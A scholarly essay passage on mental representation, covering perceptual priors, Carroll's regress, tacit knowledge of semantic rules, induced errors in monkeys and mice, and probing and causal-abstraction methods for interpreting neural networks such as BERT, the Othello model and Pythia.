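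Later work by the same group complicates both readings. *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback* (Adams, Kerrigan and Graf, 2010) reports that, over several hours of training, people who learned from touch alone learned much more than those who also saw the discs in depth. The depth information showed the right shape from the start, so touch never corrected a mistake. When people got only intermittent depth information, without touch, they learned about as much as people did from touch alone. The researchers concluded that the visual system learns most when new evidence overturns an earlier percept.

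That sounds like revising an assumption in response to evidence, which Orlandi says biases do not do. Yet the researchers also compare it with blocking, in which an established cue stops an animal from learning about a new one. Orlandi could reply that conditioning is how one would expect a bias to change. The effects were still there days later, though people had presumably spent those days mostly in overhead light, so the learning seems to have been tied to the laboratory.

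Kerrigan and Adams (2013), in *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts*, found that people could learn two assumptions about the direction of light at once. After a few hours, participants treated red light as coming from roughly overhead and green light as coming from a direction 10 degrees away.

Transfer also has limits. Champion and Adams (2007), in *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, used similar training and then tested people on visual search, the task of finding an odd item among others. The training changed the light prior in judgements of shape but not in search, although it did change the preference for convex objects in search. If one stored assumption about light served the whole visual system, it should have changed in both tasks. Perhaps search relies on an earlier stage with its own light bias. This fits Orlandi's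 view that priors are local features of the machinery, though a realist could also say that vision has more than one light prior.

### Does perception represent probabilities?

Even if the visual system represents bumps and the direction of light, it might not represent how probable they are. Gross considers experiments that look for signs of probabilities in the processing between stimulus and response. In one, Ruben van Bergen and colleagues (2015) had people judge the angle of striped patches while a scanner recorded activity in early visual areas. For each trial, they used that activity to estimate how wide a range of angles was compatible with the brain's response. People's judgements varied less when the range was narrower, and they were more prone to the familiar error of seeing lines close to vertical or horizontal as more tilted than they are when it was wider. The link with variability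 held even among trials with the same angle, so differences in how hard the angles are to judge can't fully explain it.

Edgar Walker and colleagues found something similar in macaques. They trained an artificial network on 80 percent of their recordings and used it to decode the rest. The full spread of probabilities predicted the monkeys' choices better than a single best estimate did. Gross considers these results far from conclusive, but thinks they provide some evidence of an inner state that carries information about uncertainty and affects what the animal does.

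The philosopher Ned Block objects that something can be sensitive to a property without representing it. In one experiment, pea plants grew their roots differently depending on how much the nutrient supply varied from place to place, but few people would say that the plants represented this variation.

Gross has two replies. The first is that states in the visual cortex seem to meet Shea's conditions, because they carry information about probabilities and this information helps explain how vision succeeds. Some people will worry that the pea plants meet those conditions too. The second reply is that the probabilities might not be part of the content. A belief that there is a 70 percent chance of rain is about a probability, but someone can be 70 percent confident that it will rain without having a concept of probability, as young children and some animals may be. A state in the visual cortex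 could likewise represent that a line is tilted, and the probability could be part of the system's attitude to that content, as its degree of confidence. Block's objection would then not apply, because an attitude depends only on what a state does in the system and does not have to represent anything further.

The same distinction may help with priors. Orlandi observes that priors do not need accuracy conditions to do their main job. But a confidence of 0.8 that there is a bump does not need its own accuracy condition, because the hypothesis that there is a bump already has one. This defence assumes that the visual system has such a hypothesis before the person sees a bump. Orlandi can reply that at that stage there are only detectors, so the confidence has nothing to be about.

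## When a process represents the rule it follows

Burge thinks the visual system follows principles it does not represent, and Orlandi makes a similar claim about priors. Both rely on the distinction between following a rule and representing it, which also applies to much simpler systems.

On Chesil Beach in England, the waves have sorted the pebbles so that the larger ones lie further east. The beach conforms to the rule "larger stones go further east", but nobody built it to do so, and nothing has malfunctioned if a storm mixes the stones up. In a coin-sorting machine, coins roll past a row of slots, each wider than the last and with a box beneath it, and drop through the first one they fit. Someone built the machine to follow the rule "smaller coins go in earlier boxes", so it has malfunctioned if a large coin ends up in the first box. A new cashier might sort the same coins by reading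 a card that lists which coin goes where. A representation of the rule guides the sorting only in the cashier's case.

The cashier can go wrong by faithfully following a misprinted card or by misreading a correct one. This distinction is hard to draw for the machine. If one of its slots is too wide, we can repair the slot without deciding whether the machine was following the wrong rule correctly or the right rule incorrectly.

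### Why some rules must go unrepresented

Not every rule in a process can work like the cashier's card, for a reason that Lewis Carroll gave in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises:

(A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

But the Tortoise does not yet accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a further premise (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, because nobody has established that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes this down as premise D, and then needs a premise E. When the narrator of *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* returns some months later, Achilles's notebook contains a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several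 million more.

The usual moral, as Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* explains, is that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. Each new premise gives the Tortoise more to reason from, but at some point the Tortoise has to draw a conclusion, which it can't do just by adding premises.

The same is true of a calculator that reads its instruction for carrying from memory. Some part has to read the instruction and act on it. That part could follow a second stored instruction, "follow the first instruction", but then another part would have to read the second one. Eventually some part must act as it does only because of how it is built.

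Carroll's regress rules out only a process in which every rule takes effect by being represented. It does not show that any particular rule is impossible to represent. A computer could even store a complete description of its own circuits, which would represent every rule it follows, but the circuits would not use that description to work. A realist about perceptual priors can accept Carroll's argument and say that the visual system represents the priors but not Bayes' rule.

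### The program that wanted its queen out

Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett pointed out that nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". According to *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000), cases like this motivate Dennett's claim that beliefs and desires need not be internal states that cause behaviour. The remark is true from the intentional stance because it predicts what the program will do.

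In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) describes several things that might be going on inside such a program. The simplest is that the program contains a general instruction to set itself the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. If those circumstances usually occur early in the game, the program will construct the goal "deploy the queen". Someone who read only the program would find no mention of an early queen, but the running program would have a state with roughly that content. Cummins sets this case aside because Dennett presumably meant a program that never constructs such a goal.

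Alternatively, the queen may come out early because of the order in which the program considers moves. Suppose it starts with its lowest-rated pieces, which would normally keep the queen at home, and considers a higher-rated piece only if it finds no acceptable move with a lower one. Suppose also that it scores moves for aggressiveness, which suits the later stages of a game, and accepts only moves that score at least 5. In a typical opening, its best move might score 2 with a pawn, 3 with a knight, 4 with a bishop and 6 with the queen. The program then rejects the others and moves the queen, even though none of its states is about bringing out the queen early. With a threshold of 4, it would move the bishop instead.

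The cause of the early queen may also lie partly outside the program. Perhaps the program uses poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents respond so that only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins compares this to directions to his house that mention only left and right turns and numbers of intersections and houses. To find out where he lives, or even whether another such list leads to the same house, someone would have to follow the directions through the streets or on a map. Together with the streets, the directions do give the location of his house, and someone who ended up at the bus depot could fairly complain. Similarly, the early queen depends on the opponents as much as on the program.

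Finally, even if the program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", Cummins denies that it thinks it should deploy the queen early. It carries out the instruction without representing it, just as a rubber band stretches without representing a rule about stretching. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it constructs a record of them, stores it and reasons from it.

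Although anyone can read the instruction on the computer's disk, Cummins argues that the disk represents it to the interpreter, the separate software that reads the chess program and carries it out. If an engineer built the same program directly into a circuit, the circuit would make the same moves without anything reading the instruction. So to show that a process in a machine or brain represents the rule it follows, we have to find the stored rule and also determine which system reads it.

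The designer's remark could summarize any of these programs well, although they work quite differently. But Cummins's verdict on the last one depends partly on his standard for belief, which requires that a system can use a content as a premise and revise it in response to evidence. Liberals require less of a representation, since hardly any of them would say that a frog's retina has beliefs. The instruction may fail even a liberal standard, because once it is built into the circuit, there may be no separate state that has its content and that another part of the system uses.

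### Ten names and ten predicates

Speakers of a language follow many rules that they cannot state. Linguists and philosophers often say that speakers know these rules tacitly, but this could mean several things. *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* (Wright 1986) distinguishes two views of a theory whose axioms state the meanings of expressions. On one view, speakers implicitly believe the axioms. On the other, which Wright finds in the work of Gareth Evans, the axioms describe speakers' dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean.

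In 1981 Evans proposed a test for whether a speaker tacitly knows one theory rather than another. He imagined a language with ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so the language has a hundred sentences. If "a" names John and "F" means bald, "Fa" means that John is bald.

One theory of this language has a hundred separate axioms, such as "'Fa' is true if and only if John is bald". Another has twenty-one. Ten say what the names refer to, ten say what the predicates apply to, and one says how to combine them:

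A sentence made of a predicate and a name is true if and only if the predicate applies to what the name refers to.

To work out what "Fa" means, we combine this with the axioms for "F" and "a". The two theories give the same meaning to every sentence, so asking a fluent speaker what the sentences mean would not tell us which theory describes the speaker better. But the theories lead us to expect different things when the speaker's abilities change:

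| What happens | With a hundred axioms | With twenty-one axioms |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker learns one sentence with a new name | understands 1 new sentence | understands 10 new sentences |
| The speaker loses one axiom that mentions "a" | loses 1 sentence | loses 10 sentences |
| The speaker learns that "a" in "Fa" names Jack, not John | reinterprets 1 sentence | reinterprets 10 sentences |
| The speaker loses the axiom for combining | there is no such axiom | loses all 100 sentences |

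The difference in learning can be large. Suppose someone learns the ten sentences that contain "a" and the other nine that contain "F", which together include every name and predicate. A learner who picks up the meanings of the parts could then understand the other eighty-one sentences without further teaching, but a learner who acquired a separate axiom for each sentence would understand only the nineteen.

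These patterns are evidence of what is inside the speaker, but they can mislead. A speaker who stored all hundred meanings separately might lose the ten sentences with "a" to a single injury because the brain happened to store them close together. Such a speaker might also notice that the same name occurs in ten sentences and consciously reinterpret them all.

Martin Davies therefore restated the test in terms of causes. A speaker tacitly knows that "a" names John if a single state helps to cause the speaker to understand all ten sentences that contain "a". More generally, the causal structure of the speaker's ability has to mirror the structure of the theory, so if the theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, one state must contribute to understanding all of them.

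Davies thought that the test could distinguish even theories that differ by a single axiom. We can reduce the twenty-one axioms to twenty by having each predicate's axiom specify how the predicate combines with a name. The axiom for "F" would then be that any sentence made of "F" and a name is true if and only if the thing named is bald. If the twenty-one axioms describe the speaker, there is a state that contributes to understanding all hundred sentences, so damaging it would affect them all. If the twenty axioms describe the speaker, each state contributes to only ten sentences. Whether there is a common state is a fact about the speaker's brain, even if both theories seem equally natural to us.

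### Content or shared machinery?

Passing Davies's test shows that a speaker's abilities have a common cause, but it is less clear that this cause represents anything. Suppose a panel has a hundred light bulbs in ten rows and ten columns, and each bulb lights up when the wires for its row and column are both live. Cutting the wire for one row makes ten bulbs go dark, whereas if each bulb had its own circuit, cutting one circuit would affect only one bulb. The panel with shared wires has the kind of causal structure that the twenty-one axioms describe, but none of its wires represents anything.

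Davies could reply that his test applies only to steps between states that already have content. When the speaker hears a sentence and forms a belief about its meaning, both states have content, whereas a switch and a light bulb have none. This reply excludes the panel, but the process connecting the speaker's two states may still be a mechanism with no content of its own.

Evans distinguished tacit knowledge from belief. A rat that gets sick from a food may avoid it afterwards, and do nothing else with what it has learned. Someone who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it too, but can also warn a friend or feed it to an enemy. Evans thought a belief can serve many projects in this way. A speaker's tacit knowledge of the axiom for "a" is more like the rat's state, because it helps the speaker understand sentences and may not be available for anything else.

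Ramsey, in *Tacit representation and its problems* (2007), doubts that tacit knowledge of this kind involves representation at all. People who appeal to it infer from a system's dispositions that the system inexplicitly represents something, and Ramsey thinks this supposed kind of representation explains no more than the notion of a receptor does. In *Demands on a representational theory*, he complains that many people are willing to say that whatever machinery gives a system an ability implicitly represents its know-how. If so, it would be virtually impossible to explain an ability without representations, and the claim that minds contain them would no longer be interesting. In *Metaphor and Truth* (2011), a review of Ramsey's book, Tonneau highlights the book's warning that some notions of representation are so general that rocks would count as knowing how to roll down a hill.

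Davies's test is stricter than this. A speaker who stored the meanings of a hundred sentences separately would fail it for the axiom about "a", despite understanding every sentence. To say that a speaker passes is therefore to make a claim that could turn out to be false, which is one thing Ramsey wants from a theory of representation. But the claim is about causal structure, and to meet Ramsey's job description challenge, a theory must also explain what makes that structure work as a representation.

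There may be an answer for the names. Suppose a speaker's state for "a" leads them to think of Jack when everyone else is talking about John. They will misunderstand ten sentences, each time with the right predicate but the wrong man in mind. A single error about what "a" refers to explains all ten mistakes, much as a single error about the target's position explains the misses of someone wearing prism goggles. On Shea's account, this is a reason to think the state represents what "a" refers to.

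It is more doubtful whether we can say the same about the state that combines names and predicates. Suppose it led the speaker to take "Fa" to mean that John is not bald, "Gb" to mean that Harry is not happy, and so on. We could say that the state embodies a false assumption about the language, but we could equally well say that it adds a "not" wherever it operates. The machine with a slot that is too wide posed a similar problem. Calling the fault a false assumption about English, for example, adds a comparison with what other speakers do, but someone who doubts that the state has content can make the same comparison and call the difference a mismatch.

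### Steps that depend on what a state is about

The rule for combining names and predicates is about a particular language, and another language could have had a different one. The rule the Tortoise refuses to apply is more general, since it applies to any subject matter. In work after his 2018 book, Shea draws a distinction that helps here, between transitions that depend on the particular contents of the representations they connect and transitions that do not.

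Suppose a system goes directly from a state that means "it is raining" to one that means "the streets are wet". This step is sensible because rain makes streets wet. If the first state had meant "it is Tuesday" and nothing else had changed, the same causal step would have been useless. By contrast, going from "it is raining and it is Tuesday" to "it is raining" is sensible whatever the two parts mean, as long as "and" keeps its meaning, because the step never leads from a truth to a falsehood.

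A system can also conclude that the streets are wet by storing the premise "if it is raining, the streets are wet" and applying a general rule for reasoning with "if". The stored premise then has the content that the direct step relied on. Carroll's regress limits this replacement, because we can turn one transition after another into a stored premise, but the system will always need some transition to apply its premises.

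The two systems are not interchangeable, even if they reach the same conclusion about the streets. Cummins gives the example of repairing an appliance that won't start. A novice believes that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and has to infer from this that checking the plug is a good idea. An expert has the rule "if it doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in" and checks the plug immediately. Cummins denies that they know the same thing in two forms. The expert's rule specifies what to do, while the novice's inference takes longer and leads to different mistakes. But the novice could also use the belief for other purposes, such as unplugging a machine so that a child can't start it, which an expert with only the rule could not do.

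This affects what content, if any, we should ascribe to a transition. A general step is valid or invalid, as a written argument is. We can explain what is wrong with a step from "P or Q" to "P" without saying that it misrepresents the world, since there seems to be no fact about the subject matter of P or Q that the step itself could get wrong.

There is more reason to ascribe content to the direct step from rain to wet streets, since it relies on a fact about the world. If the city puts a roof over its streets, the step will start to produce false conclusions, and it is natural to say that the system wrongly assumes that rain makes the streets wet. Cummins would call this assumption inexplicit information, which he allows can be false. He thinks we can rightly describe a system in terms of such information even though the system does not represent it.

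However, a direct step by itself supports only a very limited assumption. The step from rain to wet streets would be just as reliable if the streets had a roof and the city washed them whenever it rained. The system's behaviour therefore gives us no reason to say it assumes that rain wets the streets rather than that the city does. At most, it assumes that the streets are wet when it rains. Similarly, a visual system that goes from "brighter at the top" to "bump" might be relying equally well on light from above or on bumps having paler tops. We would have more reason to ascribe an assumption about light if one adjustable factor affected many transitions the way a change in the light's direction would, as the training with touch suggested for shape and lightness.

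But we would then be ascribing the content to the factor that the transitions share, rather than to any one transition. That factor could be a lasting state of the system, such as the strength of a set of connections, even if nothing reads it as the cashier reads her card. A conservative could still deny that this state represents anything, but it would give the content a vehicle, which a bare step from one state to another does not. To find out whether a system contains such a state, researchers would have to change the candidate state and see whether all the transitions that supposedly depend on it change too.

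## What experiments on brains and artificial networks can show

Most research on inner states begins with recording, which researchers use to find a state that varies with something in the world. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things they might then establish: that the state carries information, that the information is useful for the system's goals, that it is in a format later parts of the system could use, and that the system actually uses it.

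A state can have some of these features without the others. A rat looking for cheese in a maze may have cells whose firing makes the texture of the walls easy to read, but the texture does not help it find the cheese. If the rat starts looking for somewhere to climb out, the same information becomes useful. By contrast, signals from the retina carry information that animals need about which objects are in view, but later parts of the brain cannot readily use it in that form.

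Neuroscientists usually test the format with a linear decoder, which multiplies each cell's activity by a fixed weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose two neighbouring light-sensitive cells are each on (1) or off (0), and there is an edge between them when exactly one is on. The two states together determine whether there is an edge, but no linear decoder can classify all four combinations correctly. To detect the edge in both (1, 0) and (0, 1), each weight must exceed the threshold. The threshold can't be below zero, or the decoder would detect an edge when both cells are off. So the sum of the weights also exceeds the threshold, and the decoder wrongly detects an edge when both cells are on.

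Two further cells solve the problem if one computes max(0, a − b) and the other max(0, b − a), where a and b are the states of the original cells. The new cells' activities sum to 1 when there is an edge and to 0 when there is not. They carry only information that was already in a and b, but a simple reader can now use it. Baker and colleagues likewise describe the stages between the retina and object recognition as reformatting information that was present from the start.

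However, whether a format is usable depends on what reads it. A person's brain eventually recognises a cat from the retina's signals, so one could say that the retina represents cats for that brain, as an encrypted file represents its text for anyone with the key. A linear decoder only stands in for the real reader, and even a single neuron can do more than add up its inputs.

Many machine-learning researchers call any internal state that carries information a representation, but all the philosophical views in this dispute require more than that. Chang and Tsao went further by finding useful information in a usable format in face cells, which shows how a brain might perform a task. Liberals such as Artiga and Shea still want evidence that the brain does perform it that way, because their theories require the state to have a function.

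### Stimulating cells in monkeys and mice

In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome reported an experiment that directly tested whether monkeys use the activity of particular brain cells to make a judgement. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots, only some of which moved together, and had to report which way those dots were going. Cells in a visual area called MT each respond most to a particular direction of motion, and cells that respond to similar directions lie close together. While the dots were moving, the researchers passed a weak electric current through a cluster of these cells. The monkeys' judgements shifted toward the direction to which the stimulated cells respond most.

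A current that merely disrupted the area would have had a different effect. Suppose a monkey chooses between "up" and "down" and is right on 70 percent of trials for each direction. Disruption might reduce both scores to 50 percent. But if stimulating cells that prefer upward motion makes the monkey answer "up" more often, its score will rise when the dots go up and fall when they go down.

In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment with place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular place. These are the cells in Shea's example of the rat that misses its food because its brain misrepresents where it is. Robinson and colleagues tried to cause such a mistake in mice.

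Each mouse ran along a two-metre virtual track with its head held still. To get sugar water, it had to wait three seconds in a reward zone and lick at least three times. A trial failed if the mouse licked more than ten times outside the zone or ran into the wall at the end. Trained mice succeeded on about 61 percent of trials. The researchers recorded roughly 600 cells per session and picked out those that fired mainly in the reward zone or mainly near the start. The cells were sensitive to light, so a laser could activate the chosen ones for a second as the mouse passed a point in the middle of the track.

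When the researchers activated reward-zone cells, the mice licked more in the middle of the track, where licking earned them nothing, even though only about 15 of these cells responded on average. The increase held across 12 sessions with 8 mice (p = 0.0098). Activating cells that were not place cells did not increase licking, although more cells responded in those sessions. Activating start-zone cells did not increase licking either. Instead, the mice spent more time beyond the reward zone, and they overshot it more often than in the sessions with reward-zone cells.

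The mice behaved as they might if they were wrong or unsure about where they were. Another possible explanation is that reward-zone cells simply cause licking and start-zone cells simply cause running, since mice normally lick in the reward zone and run fast near the start. However, activating start-zone cells did not measurably change the mice's speed at the time, and the mice overshot the reward zone after the stimulation had ended. On some trials they stopped in the reward zone but failed to lick in time, which does not look like an urge to run. The evidence is not conclusive, partly because the stimulation also affected other place cells, many of which later fired at different points on the track.

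### What an induced error adds

Decoding a brain state cannot show that the state affects behaviour, and Baker and colleagues cite work in which decodable information had no effect. In the mouse experiment, the researchers changed the state while the mouse's position stayed the same, and the mouse then did what would have been right in the reward zone. This shows that the state affects behaviour and gives some evidence of what it represents.

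Because the researchers know which cells they activated in the mice, they also do not have to infer the source of the error from the mistake itself. A miss like those of people in prism goggles could come from an inaccurate state or from what Baker and colleagues call misuse of an accurate one.

On Shea's account, this is nearly all the evidence one could want. The mice had learned through reward to lick in the right place, so feedback had stabilised that outcome. The place cells carry information about where the mouse is, and the experiment suggests that the mouse uses that information to succeed.

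This would probably not satisfy Ramsey, because even a firing pin can produce an "error" of this kind. If a gunsmith pushes the pin forward by hand, the gun goes off as if someone had pulled the trigger. Ramsey's test requires something more like a map, and the overshooting may be partial evidence of one. Suppose a mouse is 80 centimetres past the start and 60 centimetres short of the reward zone. If it used its place cells as a map and took itself to be at the start, it would act as if it had 140 centimetres to go and would run past the zone. The relations among the cells' places would then help to explain the mistake, as the spacing of bends in the groove explains the toy car's turns. To test this properly, researchers would have to activate cells for several different places and see whether the size of the overshoot changed to match.

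Burge already accepts that animals perceive motion, so the monkey experiment would fit his view, but he doesn't need it as support. The mice are a harder case for him. The obvious explanation of the misplaced licks is that the mouse was wrong about where it was, and this explanation relies on the idea of accuracy. But he could say that activity in the reward-zone cells leads to licking and that this explains enough, as he does with the salmon's comparison of two smells. Egan would accept every finding in both experiments as a fact about causes. On her view, "the mouse took itself to be in the reward zone" is a helpful summary of those facts.

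An induced error also leaves much undecided about what a process represents. If a monkey holds its eyes still, upward motion in the world always produces the same motion across its retina, so the bias in its answers is consistent with a representation of either motion. Changing the stimulus can narrow the options. Baker and colleagues discuss experiments in which frogs hunted cardboard shapes as readily as worms, which suggests that the frogs use only features the two share. But frogs that see cardboard as worms would behave the same way, so Millikan and Neander can both accept this result.

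### Three conditions and the trouble with probes

Researchers can read and change every internal state of an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. These networks consist of layers of simple units, and the activity of a layer is a list of numbers called an activation vector. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three conditions for saying that such activity represents a property of a text. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property.

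Harding imagines that the language model BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and that a researcher suggests BERT has classified the noun "waltzes" as a verb. To support this, she could show that activity in BERT varies with parts of speech and that removing this information makes BERT worse at the task. She could then check whether the activity for "waltzes" resembles BERT's usual activity for verbs. If BERT accepted the sentence once she changed that activity to the pattern for nouns, the misrepresentation would explain the mistake. Unlike Robinson and colleagues, who changed a state in animals to cause errors, she would be changing one to correct an error.

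Not everyone thinks we need the third condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant alongside requirements of accuracy and use, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out of its test for representation. Omitting it seems reasonable if we only want to find representations, because once we know what a network uses a state for, we usually know what would count as an error. But a liberal theory of representation still has to allow for error.

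To test the first condition, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a property of the input from the network's activation vectors. For example, they run the network on many sentences, record its activity, and label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They train the probe on some of this data and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts the labels better than chance, the activity carries information about parts of speech. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this method with theories that base content on information.

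The probe is also trained, so it may have learned from the labelled examples that "dog" is a noun. It would then need the network's activity only to identify the word. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always have label 7 and "run" always label 3. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to encode these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which. Suppose a powerful probe scores 97 percent on parts of speech and 93 percent on the arbitrary labels, while a simpler one scores 96 and 70. The powerful probe's score on parts of speech is higher, but it is weaker evidence that the network encodes them, because the probe could have got nearly all of that score by memorising.

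*Conditional probing* (2021) offers another check, which measures how much a network's activity adds to a baseline. For example, researchers could compare a probe that identifies parts of speech from the word alone with one that also receives activity from a later layer. If the second probe does no better, the later layer has not made any more information about parts of speech available to it. These controls help with the first condition and with the question of format, but none shows that the network uses what the probe finds.

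### The Othello network

The best-known early study to combine probes with interventions used the board game Othello, in which players turn over each other's discs by trapping them in a line. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues described a small network they had trained to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. They trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly, but more flexible ones recovered the board with few errors.

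Li and colleagues also changed the network's activity until the probe decoded a different board, for example one with a disc of the other colour on one square. The network's predictions then largely matched the moves legal on the altered board. The list of moves given to the network had not changed, so predictions that suited another position were an induced error, like the one in the mice. This is evidence, which the probes alone could not provide, that the network uses the board information in its activity to predict moves.

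Neel Nanda and colleagues soon found that linear probes work well after all if they distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, instead of black discs from white. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then m × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. No linear decoder can compute this product from m and t, for much the same reason that none could detect the edge between the two light-sensitive cells. But a probe that distinguishes "mine" from "theirs" needs only m. Nanda and colleagues also used this simpler code to change the network's moves.

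The flexible probe had therefore computed part of the answer itself, by converting "mine" into "black". The network contained the information about colour, but not in the most usable format. This also affects what we should say the network represents, because it apparently sorts discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, not by colour. Heemskerk would say that the mechanism supports this description, while Egan could reply that either description is a gloss on the same causes. The dispute about language models includes the question of whether a network trained only on lists of moves can represent a board at all.

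Some networks use a nonlinear code. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss small networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which a vector's direction stores a symbol and its order of magnitude stores the symbol's position. They knew of no large language model that stores a causally important variable nonlinearly, although some features of these models take up several dimensions. Because a network can store information nonlinearly, a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the information is absent.

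### Matching a network to an algorithm

An explanation of how a network performs a task usually involves several states and the steps between them. Geiger and colleagues test such explanations as a whole using a theory called causal abstraction. On this theory, a network implements an algorithm if we can map the network's states onto the algorithm's so that changing a state in the network has effects that correspond to those of changing the matching state in the algorithm.

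The main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For two circles followed by a star and a moon, the answer is no, because only the first pair matches. One algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and compares the results.

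To test whether a network works this way, researchers can run it on those four objects and then on an input whose first pair does not match. They copy the internal state that supposedly stores the first pair's result from the second run into the first run. With "different" for both pairs, the algorithm's answer changes to yes. If the network's answer also changes to yes, the copied state has had the predicted effect. Researchers repeat this with many inputs and measure how often the network gives the predicted answer, which is called interchange intervention accuracy.

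The state they need to copy may be spread across units that also store other information. Let p and q be the results for the first and second pairs, with 1 for "same" and −1 for "different", and suppose two units store p + q and p − q. If the first pair matches and the second does not, the units' values are 0 and 2. To change p to −1 without affecting q, we have to change both units, to −2 and 0. We can recover p by taking half the sum of the two values. In an earlier study, Geiger and colleagues could not match the algorithm to separate sets of units in a trained network, but they could after a linear change of coordinates of this kind.

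### Mappings that match too much

The mapping can be nonlinear and, unless we limit it, as complicated as we like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under certain assumptions, an unlimited mapping can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. They assume that one could list the possible inputs, that different inputs produce different states in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has a state that would lead to it. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

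Roughly, the theorem holds because the mapping can work like a codebook. Since each state is unique to its input, the mapping can identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer after a swap, and select a state that makes the network give that answer. All of the algorithm's computation can then happen in the mapping rather than in the network.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem in philosophy, arguing that if implementing a computation only requires a mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost any object implements almost any computation. David Chalmers and others answered that the mapping must also preserve causal relations, so that changing one part of the system affects the others as the computation requires. Sutter and colleagues' result shows that this requirement is not enough by itself, because their mappings pass a causal test of that kind.

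The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained small three-layer networks on the task with two pairs. Linear mappings matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer, and this drop suggested where the network works out each pair. Flexible mappings matched the algorithm almost perfectly in every layer, so the drop disappeared. They even reached more than 80 percent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

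The researchers then tested language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to" with the right name. Only the two larger models learned to do this, but flexible mappings matched the proposed algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect even before training. Since the algorithm also matched models that could not do the task, such a match alone does not explain how a model does it.

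Linear mappings gave more believable results. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 steps of training, and the linear mapping's score rose with the model's performance. The most flexible mapping scored nearly perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues admit that this pattern makes a linear code seem more likely, but they could not give a formal reason for preferring it. The linear mapping also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have been doing part of the task.

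### Which mappings explain something?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They grant that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some mapping of this kind exists, but they deny that every such claim explains what the network does. They also suggest that the complicated mappings are hard to find in practice, since Sutter and colleagues could not learn them even with a flexible network. But in the task with pairs, this failure occurred with only one of the three algorithms, the one that copies the first object and works out the rest in a single step. Flexible mappings matched the other two almost perfectly.

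One of Geiger and colleagues' own examples shows more clearly what can go wrong. In it, a circuit has two inner parts. The first works out whether the first pair of objects matches, but nothing uses its result. The second takes in all four objects and produces the final answer in one step. Neither part works out whether the second pair matches. Yet a mapping can treat "the second pair matches" as true whenever the two parts agree, and in normal operation this is always correct. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is no, the parts disagree, and the second pair must not match.

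Under this mapping, an experimenter can change the result for the first pair only by replacing the rule that the second part follows, not by changing the parts' states. Geiger and colleagues conclude that if the circuit represents the first pair's result in the sense the mapping requires, the vehicle is something like an operation that one could perform on the circuit. Ramsey would have good reason to object that this describes an experimenter's control over the circuit, not anything the circuit uses. The example should also worry Egan, who holds that vehicles have their effects whether or not anyone interprets them. She too needs some limit on mappings, or her vehicles will be as easy to find as the contents she treats as a gloss.

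Geiger and colleagues look for the limit in what we want an explanation to do. We usually want it to predict new answers as well as explain those we have already seen. If a child compares shapes and faces by working out each pair separately, we can predict that she will also manage with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. A mapping that fits the old examples by memorising them gives us no such prediction. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible mapping had low accuracy on sentences with names that were not in its training data. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work in which linear mappings helped predict how language models would handle new versions of a task, such as comparing prices in another currency.

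This is a good reason to prefer some mappings, but it does not make linear ones correct in general. A network could have a nonlinear code that its later layers read easily, and the right mapping for that network would also be nonlinear. It seems better to limit mappings by what the network's later stages can read, which is how Heemskerk limits what a brain cell can encode. Researchers would then have to study those stages before deciding which mappings to allow.

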